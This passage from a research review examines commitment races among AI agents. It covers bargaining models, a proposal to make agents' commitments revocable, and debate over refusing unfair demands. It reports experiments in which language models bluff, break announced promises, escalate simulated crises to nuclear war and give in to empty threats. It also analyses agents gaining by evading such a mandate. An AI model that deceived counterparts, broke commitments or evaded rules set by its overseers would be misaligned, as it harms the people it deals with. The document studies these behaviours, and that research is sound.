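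However, the mandate would make it easier to stop the race with a fee on each attempt to commit. A gains at most q/2 by trying to commit, and only when B isn't trying, so a fee above q/2 would make the attempt pointless. The fee would have to exceed 45 percent of the pie if q were 0.9, but only 5 percent if q were 0.1. A developer that couldn't make commitments perfectly revocable might therefore still stop agents from racing by charging a modest fee.

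*Commitment Tactics in Bargaining Under Complete Information*, a review by Miettinen (2022), concludes that the central lesson of recent work is that commitments can fail. When commitments are costly and might fail, some waste may be unavoidable, even if each party knows everything relevant about the other.

### Evading the mandate

The same model shows how much an agent would gain by getting round a mandate. Suppose an agent that complies can bind itself one time in ten, and one that evades the rule can do so nine times in ten. The average shares, with A's first, are:

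| | B complies | B evades |
|---|---|---|
| A complies | 0.495, 0.495 | 0.055, 0.855 |
| A evades | 0.855, 0.055 | 0.095, 0.095 |

The agents face a Prisoner's Dilemma, because each does better by evading than by complying, whatever the other does, but both do much better if both comply than if both evade. Complying is the better response to a compliant agent only if the expected penalty for evasion is worth more than 0.36 of the pie. If evaders are caught only half the time, the penalty itself must be worth more than 0.72 of the pie.

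A one-sided mandate, by contrast, prevents deadlock. If A's commitments never bind and B's bind nine times in ten, A can always give way, and on average B gets 0.95 of the pie and A gets 0.05. Covering one side would therefore be enough if preventing conflict were the only aim. Ellingsen and Miettinen reached a similar conclusion about irrevocable commitments, seeing a very unequal relationship of authority as the only alternative to conflict.

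How far to trust these figures depends partly on whether an attempt to commit is equally likely to succeed however much a party demands. Ellingsen and Miettinen assume that it is, so in their model each party may as well demand everything. Dutta questioned this assumption. In his version with variable costs, a party keeps its commitment only if that is its best choice, and nobody demands the whole pie in equilibrium. Dutta's assumption suits an agent that can accept a penalty and withdraw, whereas Ellingsen and Miettinen's suits a program that runs unless somebody stops it, provided that extreme demands are no more likely to be stopped than moderate ones. If a human overseer were more likely to cancel extreme demands, the agent would have a reason to ask for less.

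### Commitments that wear off

In a later model by Ellingsen and Miettinen, each party can commit to an offer, but the commitment lapses at a random time. A party without a commitment can make a new one. Under their assumptions, bargaining becomes a war of attrition, in which each side holds out hoping the other will give way first. Both parties start with incompatible commitments and agree when one commitment lapses.

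Faster decay leads to more equal terms and should also shorten the wait. If each side's commitment has a 10 percent chance of lapsing on any given day, the first lapse comes after about five days on average. With a 50 percent chance, it comes after a day or two. A rule that made all commitments expire quickly would therefore limit the damage without favoring either side. But a party whose commitments last longer than the other's can expect a larger share, so agents would have a reason to look for ways to extend them.

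As with any other form of release, this helps only if it comes before the agents have punished each other.

### Commitments that almost never bind

In *Bargaining with Weak Precommitments*, Tatur asks what happens when commitments hardly ever work. He begins with the Greek debt talks of 2015. In May, Prime Minister Alexis Tsipras assured Greeks that their government could not possibly back down on pensions and labour rules, but in July he accepted terms that crossed nearly all of his red lines. It isn't obvious why he kept repeating those red lines if few people believed he would hold to them.

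In Tatur's model, a buyer and a seller each propose a price and may try to commit to it. Each attempt succeeds with a small probability ε, and the other side can't see whether it did. If the proposals clash, a party whose attempt failed can either insist on its price or offer to compromise, and if both offer to compromise, they meet in between. Tatur proved that when ε is small enough, both sides always try to commit, and they choose proposals that clash slightly. As ε shrinks towards zero, the two proposals converge, and if the parties have equally good commitment devices and are equally good at haggling, the proposals converge on the Nash bargaining solution.

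Tatur's equations imply that when the two sides divide a pie and value each slice equally, each demands half the pie plus ε/2, where ε is the probability that a commitment binds. If commitments bind one time in ten, each asks for 0.55. If they bind one time in a hundred, each asks for 0.505, and they deadlock one time in 10,000. Both still try to commit first, but doing so makes very little difference when commitments rarely bind. This is probably the most encouraging result for a mandate that covers both sides equally but works imperfectly.

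In Ellingsen and Miettinen's model, negotiators would still demand everything when commitments bind only one time in ten, because a party whose own commitment has failed has to back down. In Tatur's model, that party can still insist, and it would do so against a greedy demand, so asking for too much isn't worthwhile. A weak mandate therefore works much better if agents that are free to give way don't always do so.

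Even when both sides' commitment devices are very weak, the side with the stronger device gains an advantage, because the split depends on the devices' relative strength. If A's commitments bind twice in a thousand attempts and B's bind once, A gets about two thirds of the pie. Making both devices ten times weaker leaves that split unchanged. A mandate could therefore make nearly all commitments revocable and still leave one side with a large advantage.

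If A can never bind itself and B occasionally can, B gets its best possible price, provided the parties allow for a small chance of mistakes. Whatever price the two expect, B can ask for slightly more. A accepts the small increase because B might be bound, and B risks nothing by asking because A is never bound. B can repeat this from each new price until A has no gain left. This makes one-sided mandates look worse than they do in Dutta's table, because B can take the whole gain even with a commitment device that almost never works.

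If neither side can bind itself at all, any price can be an equilibrium. A rule that kept all the agents' commitments revocable would remove the advantage of committing, but the agents would still need some shared expectation about how to divide the gains.

Tatur also let each party choose the strength of its device, up to a limit. When the limits were low enough, each party chose the strongest device available, even though the other side learned of the choice only after naming its own price. Agents under a partial mandate could likewise be expected to use whatever power to commit the rule left them.

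Tatur then replaced commitments that are occasionally unbreakable with commitments that occasionally carry a penalty for breaking them. In the equilibria he considers most plausible, bargaining power depends on how often a party faces any penalty, and larger penalties add little as long as some are prohibitive. In the models of Muthoo and Dutta, the size of the penalty matters a great deal. A mandate that capped penalties but let agents attach them to every demand might therefore reduce bargaining power only a little in Tatur's model but a lot in theirs.

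### More than two parties

All of these models have two parties, but AI agents may often negotiate in groups. *Commitment and Conflict in Multilateral Bargaining* models groups whose members can each declare beforehand that they will reject any proposal giving them less than some minimum. The paper reports that the voting rule makes a large difference. If everyone has to agree, there is always an equilibrium that wastes some of the gains. Equilibria without waste exist only if the declarations are likely enough to bind and the group is small enough.

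This is the same problem as in Crawford's game. Commitments that bind reliably make people careful, and a partial mandate could remove some of that caution without removing the temptation to commit. But if a majority is enough for agreement, no equilibrium is wasteful. In groups, removing each member's veto may therefore be more useful than making members' commitments revocable.

### People who could not back down

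The models assume that bargainers try to get as much as they can. *Commitment in Sequential Bargaining* (Chlaß and Miettinen, 2025) tested how people behave when backing down is impossible. Pairs divided 12 euros, with one person proposing a division and the other accepting or rejecting it. If they failed to agree, the proposer got 2 euros and the responder got nothing. In one version, the responder could first announce a binding minimum, and in another, both could announce one at the same time.

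Responders who could commit demanded about half the money or slightly more, although a purely selfish responder should have demanded 10 euros, since the proposer would accept anything that left at least 2. When both sides could commit, responders' demands were even closer to half, and proposers also tended to commit to half. In later rounds, players lost almost none of the money in either version. When nobody could commit in advance, people kept rejecting low offers and losing money even in late rounds.

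So among these people, there was less conflict when commitments were irrevocable. Chlaß and Miettinen think the most likely explanations are reciprocity and a concern for equal opportunities on both sides. An even split was also an obvious choice here. Kokotajlo's two AIs disagree about what is fair and have no such common reference point, so the result is little evidence about whether they would avoid a clash.

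Chlaß and Miettinen also describe an experiment by Chen and colleagues in which responders chose both a minimum offer and the price they would pay for accepting less. Proposers conceded more when that price was high enough to make the minimum credible. Many responders nevertheless set the price too low, which kept their commitments revocable without any rule requiring it and somewhat weakened their bargaining power. They also behaved much the same whether or not they knew that the proposer had already committed.

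## Experiments with language models that bargain, commit or threaten

Researchers have run many experiments in which language models bargain with one another, threaten one another or make promises. Few let the models bind themselves, and none appears to have varied whether a commitment can be revoked, so the evidence on commitment races among AI agents is indirect. Much of it concerns agents that gain by being quick or aggressive rather than by being bound.

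### Being first without being bound

The clearest advantage to going first appeared in *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025), a simulated market in which every customer and business had an AI agent. A customer's agent looking for a restaurant with a certain dish and live music, for example, searched the listings, wrote to restaurants, received proposals with prices and paid for one. The researchers, most of them at Microsoft, tested models including GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and ran each experiment five times. Customers' agents chose the first proposal they received 60 to 100 percent of the time and hardly ever chose the third. The researchers put the advantage of replying first at 10 to 30 times, although it was only 4.5 times when GPT-4.1 hired contractors (60 percent against 13.3). Coming first in the search results made little difference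 with the leading models.

A business in this market has a reason to hurry because the customer's agent apparently stopped looking once it had an acceptable offer. The fastest restaurant would presumably have won just as often if it had been free to withdraw its proposal, so its advantage did not depend on being bound, and making proposals revocable would not slow anyone down.

Bots that trade on blockchains compete over timing in another way. Sun, Stephenson and colleagues (2023), in *Cooperative AI via Decentralized Commitment Devices*, describe front-running, in which whoever puts the transactions in order sees a trader's planned trade and inserts a profitable one just ahead of it. This isn't a commitment race, because the front-runner profits from knowing more than the trader. Sun and colleagues also expected something closer to a commitment race, in which AI agents compete to commit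 first and leave the others to respond, perhaps by flooding the network so that the others' commitments don't get through. They had no experiment to support this, and called for tests of how well AI agents coordinate when they can make commitments.

Language models that haggle over a price also seem to gain by making the first offer. In *MERIT Feedback Elicits Better Bargaining in LLM Negotiators* (2026), a buyer and a seller bargained over a camera, and the average price was lower when the buyer opened. In *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy*, Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues (2026) found that opening offers largely determined the final agreement in negotiations over several issues. Telling an agent what its counterpart wanted did not reliably get it a better deal, even though the agent understood the information.

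*When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026) compared 1,080 supply-chain negotiations that the buyer opened with 1,080 that the seller opened. The final terms followed the opening offer more closely when the buyer opened, especially on payment. Some of that link may arise because buyers in different situations made different opening offers and might have ended up with different contracts anyway.

None of these opening offers was binding, so in theory they should have had little effect. If models move towards such offers anyway, agents will gain by going first even if their commitments must be revocable, and they will still have a reason to hurry.

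### Threats in simulated nuclear crises

Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, had language models play the leaders of two rival nuclear powers. The simulation, known as Project Kahn, used GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash. Each pair of models played six games and each model played itself once, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. Every turn, both sides chose at the same time from 30 options, ranging from surrender to all-out nuclear war. Each side also announced what it would do but could do something else, and the other side saw the announcement only afterwards.

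The models often threatened each other. Payne counted 285 threats of the form "if you do this, I will do that", and the opponent de-escalated on the next turn after 27 percent of them. That figure alone doesn't show that threats fail, because opponents might have de-escalated even less often without them. GPT-5.2 made 241 of the threats and regularly failed to carry them out, and Claude came to treat it as a bluffer.

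Schelling's account suggests that threats are less likely to be believed when they can be withdrawn without penalty. But disbelief can also be dangerous. In two games with a deadline, Gemini predicted that GPT-5.2 would hold back as it had before. GPT-5.2 instead chose options so extreme that the simulation's rule for random accidents turned them into all-out nuclear war. Making threats revocable may make them less credible, but that prevents conflict only if the agents also stop carrying them out.

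Eight of the 30 options were concessions, and no model chose any of them during the tournament. The most accommodating move any model made was to return its forces to their pre-crisis positions. In this respect, the models don't look much like Kokotajlo's narrow consequentialists. Payne's prompts may partly explain this. Payne warned the models in one scenario that backing down would make allies defect, and in another that defeat would mean the end of the government.

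In each game, one side had the role of aggressor, and aggressors won 10 of the 18 games between different models. Payne describes this as a modest first-mover advantage, but if both sides were equally likely to win, aggressors would still win at least 10 of 18 games about 41 percent of the time. Aggressors also didn't move first, because both sides always moved at the same time.

Deadlines had a much larger effect. GPT-5.2 lost all four of its open-ended games against other models but won six of its eight games with a deadline. In a 15-turn contest with Claude over mineral deposits, it was behind on the final turn, used a tactical nuclear weapon and won because Claude had no turn left to respond. A driver who throws out the steering wheel in a game of chicken, by contrast, has to do it early enough for the other driver to see.

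Payne also suggests a "credibility trap", in which two sides that believe each other's threats escalate faster. When Claude played itself, both sides rated each other as highly credible, and the game reached nuclear use on turn 4 and ended on turn 7. Two copies of GPT-5.2 also rated each other as highly credible, but they played 40 turns without going beyond nuclear signalling. Each model played itself only once, and the scenarios were different, so it is hard to tell what effect credibility had.

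The main limitation of Payne's results as evidence about commitment races is that no model could bind itself. The models also knew something about their opponents when they made threats. Each started with a description of the opposing leader and estimates of the opposing forces, and later saw a record of what its opponent had announced and done. The results are evidence that models will escalate and bluff under pressure, but they don't show whether the same models would rush to commit. Payne expected newer models to replace these three soon, and they have.

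*Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (2026) uses a simpler game that isolates another reason to move early, the fear of being attacked. Two agents repeatedly choose between attacking and doing nothing, and the game ends as soon as either attacks. Each does best by attacking while the other does nothing, and worst if the roles are reversed. An agent that attacks out of fear has not committed itself to anything, so a rule about withdrawing commitments would make no difference.

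### How models respond to threats

A commitment race also requires agents that give way to commitments. For *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents*, Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues (2026) wrote 101 scenarios in which someone threatens the person a model is acting for. In one, a fraudulent company threatens to spread damaging rumours unless a restaurant owner buys a listing in its directory. The researchers sampled 20 answers from each model per scenario.

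In preliminary tests, some models seemed inclined never to give in. Others, including strong ones, often gave in to pointless threats as readily as to real ones, such as a threat to spend $100 on baking pineapple pizzas. Committing to a threat gains nothing against a model that never gives in, and it isn't needed to exploit one that gives in to pointless threats. The researchers then rewrote the prompts to make the models' answers more varied and to stop them from yielding to pointless threats, so the main results don't show how models behave by default. The models were also old, and included 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.

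Oesterheld and colleagues wanted to make threats less harmful. An agent with a surrogate goal cares as much about preventing something harmless, such as the threatener burning its own money, as about preventing the real threat. The threatener can then threaten to burn $100 instead of threatening to spend it on rumours, and the restaurant owner loses nothing if it follows through. The researchers got models to respond to the two kinds of threat in much the same way, either by training them further or by having them translate the harmless threat into the real one before answering. Instructing them to adopt the goal worked much worse. A surrogate goal helps only if the threatener believes the agent has it, so a mandate that let the agent drop the goal at will could remove the benefit.

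### How often models keep their word

If commitments are freely revocable, their value depends on how often agents keep them anyway. *When Agents Lie* (2026) reports how often models broke their announced commitments over ten rounds of play with copies of themselves. The table gives the average percentage of commitments broken in four of the games.

| Game | GPT | Claude | Llama |
|---|---|---|---|
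| Splitting a restaurant bill equally | 97 | 27 | 98 |
| Going to a bar that may be too crowded | 49 | 37 | 99 |
| Sharing a limited resource | 74 | 54 | 10 |
| Volunteering to bear a cost for everyone | 29 | 62 | 66 |

Llama kept its commitments nine times in ten when sharing a resource and almost never when splitting a bill, so a model's good record in one setting would be a poor guide to its behavior in another. In a game about contributing to a common fund, GPT broke 97 percent of its commitments in the first round and 5 percent in the last. It may not have become more cooperative, since an agent can also keep a commitment by announcing that it won't contribute and then not contributing.

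*Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* (2026) studies the decision to break a promise separately from the decision to make one. The researchers assigned each model a public announcement in one of six games, then let it choose any action in private, with no penalty for departing from the announcement. The paper found that leading models easily broke these promises when it served them. The same models might be more reliable about promises they had chosen to make. Even so, both studies suggest that the loss of reliable promises could be a serious drawback of letting agents withdraw whenever they like.

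*GT-HarmBench* (2026) comes closest to varying how firmly a party is bound. In some of its prompts, the model's counterpart has said it intends to take a certain action. In others, the counterpart has signed a legally binding contract to do so, with independent verification and a sum it must pay if it breaks the contract. This compares an announcement with a commitment that is costly to revoke. But the model doesn't decide whether to make a commitment itself, so the comparison can't show whether models would race to commit.

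Researchers have also tested models in Chicken itself, but without binding commitments. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026) includes Chicken, a version with a worse crash, and a demand game over 100 tokens. In all three, the players move simultaneously and cannot bind themselves. *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents* (2026) adds messages to a game with the same order of payoffs as Chicken, with 100 pairs of agents playing ten rounds in each condition. Both agents see both messages before they act, but the messages aren't binding.

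### Contracts that models sign

In *FRP-38*, an early experiment at the blockchain research company Flashbots, Claude 2, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 could bind themselves by agreeing to contracts that changed a game's payoffs. Cooperation rose markedly in simple games such as the Prisoner's Dilemma, but the effect was more mixed in complicated ones. These games reward agents for cooperating, so an agent had little to gain from being the first to bind itself to a greedy demand.

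GPT-4 sometimes made commitments it would have been better off without. In a game about harvesting apples, it proposed or accepted contracts that restricted picking nearby apples, even when it was surrounded by them. It then picked the apples anyway and incurred the penalty. GPT-3.5 and Claude 2 rejected contracts more often and rarely had this problem. GPT-4 seems to have made this mistake because of a tendency to cooperate, without any race to commit first. If it had been free to withdraw, it would have avoided the penalty, but the other agents would have had no assurance that it would leave the apples alone.

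There is less evidence on whether models choose irreversible commitments when better options exist. In the most drastic choice of Payne's tournament, Gemini deliberately launched an all-out nuclear attack on turn 4 of one game. But it had read in the scenario that the side that struck first would probably survive and that hesitation meant annihilation, so it may have been following the logic of the prompt. The Center on Long-Term Risk plans to test whether models endorse irreversible commitments without considering safer alternatives. The center's research agenda links to a preliminary example but includes no results, and its researchers think clear failures may appear in only a small fraction of high-stakes bargaining prompts.

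### A direct test of revocability

A direct test would have two models divide 100 tokens under three versions of the same rules. Each model first decides, without seeing the other's decision, whether to fix a demand of 70 or wait. Each then sees the other's decision and chooses whether to insist on 70 or settle. If one insists and the other settles, the one that insists gets 70 and the other gets 30. If both settle, they get 50 each, and if both insist, they get nothing.

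The versions differ only in what happens when a model that has fixed its demand wants to settle after all:

- With binding commitments, it can't.
- With costly commitments, it pays 10 tokens.
- With freely revocable commitments, it settles at no cost.

Suppose both models maximise their expected tokens and follow the same strategy. In the binding version, each would fix its demand 48 percent of the time, and both would get nothing in 28 percent of games. In the free version, a model could announce a fixed demand but would not be bound by it. If the models ignored these announcements, both would get nothing in 16 percent of games. About 200 games of each version would probably be enough to detect this difference. That is far more than Payne's 21, but still cheap to run.

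The version in which a model loses 10 tokens for dropping a fixed demand is harder to predict, because the demand may or may not persuade the other model to settle. A model gets 30 tokens by settling with an insistent counterpart, so a penalty above 30 would make the demand effectively binding.

The number of early demands would be at least as informative as the number of clashes. If the models fixed fewer demands when they could withdraw them freely, revocability would have weakened the incentive to race. If they fixed just as many but clashed less often, revocability would have helped only after the demands were made. And if models that had waited settled for 30 just as readily whether or not the other model could freely withdraw its demand, they would be responding to the opening number, as in the haggling experiments, rather than to the commitment.

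To test whether models commit before learning about each other, the experimenters could offer each model a description of its counterpart that it can read only if it waits to fix its demand. In some games, the description would reveal a joint project worth 60 tokens to each model, available only if neither has fixed a demand. A model that knew such projects were possible and still fixed its demand at once would risk losing the better outcome for a chance at 70 tokens. Other versions could make only one side's demands revocable, or hide their revocability from the other side, since theory predicts that both changes matter a great deal.

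Most of the parts for such a test already exist. *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment* (2025) describes games in which agents first choose whether to commit and then act, and other researchers have prompts for Chicken and the demand game. The prompts would need careful wording, because a model might react to the word "binding" rather than to the rule behind it. Experimenters would also have to check that the models understood the rules. Some of the models that Oesterheld and colleagues tested took "burning money" to mean wasting it, and gave in to threats that should not have mattered to them.

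## Agents that refuse unfair demands and so need not race

A commitment race can arise only among agents that give in once they learn that another agent has committed. In a comment on *The Commitment Races problem*, Yudkowsky replied that only agents who "act like idiots" when they meet another agent that seems committed would get into one. He thought a sensible agent would sometimes refuse an unfair demand, even if refusing left it with nothing, and would do so just often enough that whoever made the demand gained nothing by it on average. If everyone expects this, nobody gains by committing first.

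### How often to refuse

Yudkowsky's example is a single round of the Ultimatum Game, in which one player proposes how to divide $10 and the other accepts or refuses. If the responder refuses, neither gets anything. A narrow consequentialist accepts even $1, because $1 is better than nothing, so a proposer who recognises that the responder is a narrow consequentialist offers $1 and keeps $9.

*Ultimatum Game*, a 2016 reference page on Yudkowsky's idea, explains why two simple rules for the responder fail. A responder that thinks $5 is fair could accept any offer, but proposers would then offer it less. It could instead refuse everything below $5, but then two agents whose ideas of fairness differed by a cent would never reach a deal.

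Yudkowsky proposed refusing unfair demands some of the time. Suppose the proposer demands d dollars for itself and the responder accepts with probability p. The proposer gets nothing if the responder refuses, so it averages p × d dollars. The responder sets p slightly below 5/d, so that the proposer averages slightly less than the $5 it could have had for certain by proposing an even split. The table gives the limiting case, where p is exactly 5/d.

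| Proposer demands | Responder accepts | No deal | Proposer's average | Responder's average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $5 | always | never | $5.00 | $5.00 |
| $6 | 5/6 (83%) | 17% | $5.00 | $3.33 |
| $7 | 5/7 (71%) | 29% | $5.00 | $2.14 |
| $9 | 5/9 (56%) | 44% | $5.00 | $0.56 |

In practice the responder should accept a little less often than this, by a margin that grows with the demand. If it lowers its acceptance rate by one percentage point for each dollar demanded above $5, the proposer averages $4.94 by demanding $6 and $4.64 by demanding $9. Refusing also costs the responder money, since it would get $4 by always accepting the $6 demand. But a proposer who knows the policy has no reason to demand more than $5, so the responder should rarely have to refuse.

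The responder's decision depends on the size of the demand, not on when or how the proposer committed to it. If the newly built agent from the earlier example commits in its first hour to demanding 80 percent, an older agent with this policy accepts with a probability slightly below 5/8. The newcomer therefore averages just under half of the pie and gains nothing by committing early.

Mikhail Samin's *How to give in to threats without incentivizing them* (2024) extends the policy to threats and commitments in general. In the Chicken game described earlier, a driver gets 1 for winning and −5 for a crash, and both get 0 if both swerve. Suppose A sees B throw out the steering wheel and thinks 0 each was the fair outcome. If A swerves slightly less than five times in six, B averages slightly less than 0, so B does worse than if both had swerved. If B would get −100 for a crash instead of −5,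 A needs to keep driving straight only about 1 percent of the time.

Threats are much harder to deter when the threatener loses little by carrying them out. If a threatener would gain 10 when the target gives in and lose only 1 by carrying out the threat, the target has to refuse more than ten times in eleven to deter it. That policy is frightening to follow when the threatened harm is severe, and it has value only if the threatener knows about it beforehand.

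People already behave somewhat like this. In results that *Ultimatum Game* cites, responders accepted offers of $4 out of the $10 in 79 percent of cases, $3 in 45 percent and $1 in 20 percent. A proposer facing them would average $4.74 by demanding $6, $3.15 by demanding $7 and $1.80 by demanding $9. These responders rejected large demands more often than an agent following Yudkowsky's policy would.

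Their harshness may make sense if some other responders are soft. Suppose most responders accept a demand of $7 with 70 percent probability, which is worth $4.90 to the proposer, but soft ones accept it with 90 percent probability, which is worth $6.30. If the proposer can't tell them apart and more than one in 14 is soft, demanding $7 earns more on average than a sure $5. The others then have to refuse more often to deter it, so agents that give way easily make everyone else worse off.

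Current language models don't follow a single policy in this game. Araujo and Uhlig (2026) found in *How does AI Distribute the pie?* that the models' choices varied with the stakes and with whether the opponent was a person or an AI. Some choices maximised profit, some resembled human choices, and others gave away a large share, apparently to avoid a refusal.

### When the two sides disagree about what is fair

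Two agents that both follow Yudkowsky's policy can still sometimes fail to agree. If A thinks $5 each is fair and B thinks it deserves $6, A refuses B's demand one time in six. The two AIs that measure fairness by the Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky solutions would fail to reach a deal about 7 percent of the time, instead of going to war for certain. More deals fail when the disagreement is larger, such as three in eight if B thinks it deserves $8.

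Some waste seems unavoidable. Yudkowsky was responding to Stuart Armstrong's proof that no bargaining solution can both avoid waste entirely and give agents no reason to misrepresent what they want. The norm-switching agents of Stastny and colleagues faced a similar trade-off.

The waste can also be a worse deal for both agents instead of a gamble. Yudkowsky described this earlier version of the idea in *Cooperating with agents with different ideas of fairness, while resisting exploitation* (2013). In his example, two agents play four rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma and get 12 each if they always cooperate and 8 each if they never do. A thinks 12 each is fair, while B thinks that B should get 13 and A should get 11. If A accepted B's view, other agents would have a reason to adopt views like B's. But A can safely agree to a deal that gives A 10 and B 11. B then gets less than the 12 it would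 have got from the split A considers fair, so it doesn't benefit from its different view of fairness, and both agents still do better than 8.

When a breakdown would be catastrophic, this version looks much safer than rolling dice. But it works only if the parties can find a deal of the right size, and two drivers about to collide have no such deal.

### Parfit's island

The philosopher Derek Parfit considered agents like these in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). He imagined people who can't deceive one another and never knowingly do what is worse for themselves. In such a population, a person would benefit from becoming a "threat-fulfiller", someone who always carries out their threats, however much this hurts them. Everyone else would believe the threats and give in, so a threat-fulfiller could claim the largest share of any joint gain, or even enslave people. Parfit's answer was to become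 a "threat-ignorer", who never gives in to threats. A threat-fulfiller has no reason to threaten someone who will certainly refuse, because they would then have to carry out a threat that hurts them too.

In one of Parfit's cases, two people share a desert island. One is a threat-fulfiller with a bomb that could blow up the island, and he forces the other to work for him. Killing him would not help, because the bomb goes off unless he regularly dials a secret number. But the slave can free himself by visibly becoming a threat-ignorer.

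Parfit mentions in passing that the master foolishly did not threaten to disregard the slave's becoming a threat-ignorer. A more careful master would have announced that he would set off the bomb even then, and the slave would have had to change before hearing the announcement. So they are in a commitment race, and the slave escapes only because the master did not make this threat first.

The former master then forgets for a moment that the other man has become a threat-ignorer, and threatens to blow them both up unless the man hands over a coconut. The threat-ignorer refuses, and both die. Parfit concluded that becoming a threat-ignorer had been rational but refusing was irrational, because the refusal was disastrous for the man who refused and better for no one. On Yudkowsky's view, if refusing is the best policy, an agent should also refuse when it is actually threatened.

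Randomising would probably have saved both men. If the master values his life a million times as much as a coconut, the other man can deter the threat by refusing about one time in a million. But neither kind of refusal deters a threatener who has forgotten about it.

### Whether early AIs would reason this way

Kokotajlo accepted Yudkowsky's point about rational agents. He had said that races occur among narrow consequentialists, and an agent that turns down $4 to discourage unfair demands isn't one. But he doubted that the AIs people actually build would be so sensible. Most experts, if asked today to explain rationality, would offer a theory on which the agent gives in to unfair demands. Developers might build such a theory into an AI, or a young AI might pick it up from its surroundings. Narrow consequentialism also works well for an agent acting alone. By the time an AI could change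 itself into something better, it might already be racing.

In later comments Kokotajlo was more hopeful, though he still considered the problem one of his top priorities. He expected realistic agents to learn some defences against exploitation, and noted that bullying is a bad strategy if many of the intended victims will resist or gang up on the bully. An AI could also put off thinking about what hostile agents might commit to until it had found a good way to bargain.

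Wei Dai, who originated updateless decision theory, was less confident. He observed that people often give in even to empty threats, and that governments negotiate with terrorists fairly often. AIs that learn from people or defer to them may therefore be no better at resisting threats than people are, and they may face threats that human experience has not prepared them for. Kokotajlo answered that most people would probably pay a ransom for someone they loved, yet kidnapping is not a major problem because governments suppress it. Since the protection in his example comes from law enforcement rather than from victims' refusal to pay, it supports having some rules for AI agents, though not necessarily rules about revoking commitments.

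Wei Dai, who had been thinking about commitment races on and off since 2009, also objected that he didn't know how to turn Yudkowsky's answer for one game into a general decision theory, even an informal one. He thought the solution might simply be that everyone tries to win the race as cleverly as they can. Yudkowsky agreed that there was a structural problem he couldn't resolve. He said he had described properties that a solution should have, and did not claim to have derived one.

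The gap matters because the policy starts from a fair amount, and few real disputes have an obvious one. *Cooperative Oracles* (2017) makes the 2013 proposal more formal and general by giving each player a set of outcomes in which it doesn't consider itself exploited. But it doesn't specify how each player should choose its set, which is what Kokotajlo's two AIs disagree about.

### The other side can use the same argument

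The same arithmetic can enforce an unfair division equally well. A responder who insists on $8 can accept a demand of d with a probability slightly below 2/d, and a proposer who only maximises its average payoff will then offer $8. If two agents each insist on $8, the responder accepts the proposer's demand at most one time in four, so at least three quarters of their deals fail.

Anthony DiGiovanni, who works on preventing conflict between AIs, argued that a policy of refusing unfair demands deters only agents that adjust to it. An agent considering a greedy demand can reason exactly as the refuser does, concluding that it will lose bargaining power if it accommodates other agents' policies, and so should fix its demand and ignore those policies. DiGiovanni stressed that such an agent need not be stupid, because the commitment looked profitable when the agent made it.

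Kokotajlo replied that an agent that never gives in can't be exploited, since exploitation means the exploiter benefits. He agreed that such an agent could still suffer whatever the other side had committed to doing. DiGiovanni thought such commitments would be rare overall, because an agent would probably need extreme values and little to lose to want to make one.

Martín Soto described how a counterpart might use Yudkowsky's method against an agent. He gave no numbers, but suppose A and B are splitting $10 and A considers $5 fair. B examines A's policy before they deal. If A insists on $5, B walks away half the time, but if A will settle for $3, B always makes the deal. A therefore averages $2.50 by insisting on $5 and gets $3 by settling. B gets $7 if A settles, but averages only $2.50 if A insists, when it could have had $5 by always accepting an even split. B expects to gain from this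 policy if it thinks the chance that A will settle is above 5/9 (about 56 percent).

Yudkowsky answered that sufficiently smart agents would not reward an opponent for trying to outdo them like this, and would simply refuse one who tried. Soto pointed out that the refuser loses money too. He also considered the principle of never rewarding such attempts to be a view about fairness that other superintelligences might not share. A new AI that expected most others to predict its behaviour and adapt to it would have good reason to be stubborn. In *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems* (2024), Soto wrote that he had read no convincing argument that most superintelligences will converge on beliefs or notions of fairness that let them coordinate. DiGiovanni took the continuing disagreement about decision theory among well-informed people as evidence that superintelligences might not converge.

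Threateners and their targets may not be in symmetrical positions. A reader of Samin's post who raised the same objection suggested that targets might cooperate with one another, which would favour refusal, but that other asymmetries might favour the threateners. On balance, Yudkowsky has shown that intelligent agents don't have to race, though the replies show that intelligence alone may not stop them. Whether they race depends largely on what each agent believes about the others before it has learned much about them, which is the period Kokotajlo's argument is about.

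### Rocks with ultimatums

Some counterparts can't respond to anyone's policy. If a boulder rolls into the road, a driver should swerve, because swerving doesn't cause more boulders to roll. Similarly, a farmer shouldn't refuse a field's grain on the grounds that the yield is "unfair". But if someone has designed a robot to insist on $9 of the $10, *Ultimatum Game* recommends giving it $9 no more than 55 percent of the time. Otherwise other agents could profit by becoming similar robots. People seem to draw this distinction too, since they accept an offer of $2 far more often when they know the experimenter has forbidden the proposer to offer more.

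An agent can therefore gain by passing for a boulder. This is a problem for *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve*, which proposes that an agent commit before simulating anyone else. A day after posting it in April 2025, the writer gave the plan only a 75 percent chance of working, because an agent might accidentally imagine a rival accurately. Three days later, the writer found the boulder problem, which is more serious.

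The flaw was that each agent has a reason to add an exception to its commitment. It could promise to yield to any counterpart that had turned itself into "a rock with an ultimatum" before that counterpart could know about the exception. For a single agent, the exception seems to have no downside. It avoids fights with such rocks, and it can't encourage others to become rocks because it doesn't cover any that did so in response to it. But if many agents add the exception, turning into a rock without checking how others will react becomes a winning move, and the race starts again.

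A commenter had argued that agents should refuse rocks' demands anyway, to punish the earlier decision to become a rock. If greedy agents often disguised themselves as rocks, others would learn to suspect every rock. The writer came to think this might be a better argument than the original, but was less certain than before that commitment races end fairly.

The post's proposal for handling small overlaps between demands held up. Suppose two agents each commit to taking 51 percent of a pie. Each also commits to destroying whatever the other takes above 49 percent, plus half a percentage point more for every point by which its own share falls short of 51. Each ends up with 47 percent. Without the second punishment, an agent could demand 70 percent at no risk, because it would still keep 49 if the other agent refused to yield. The losses grow quickly as the demands increase. If both commit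 to 55 percent under the same kind of rule, each is left with 35.

### Refusal under a revocability mandate

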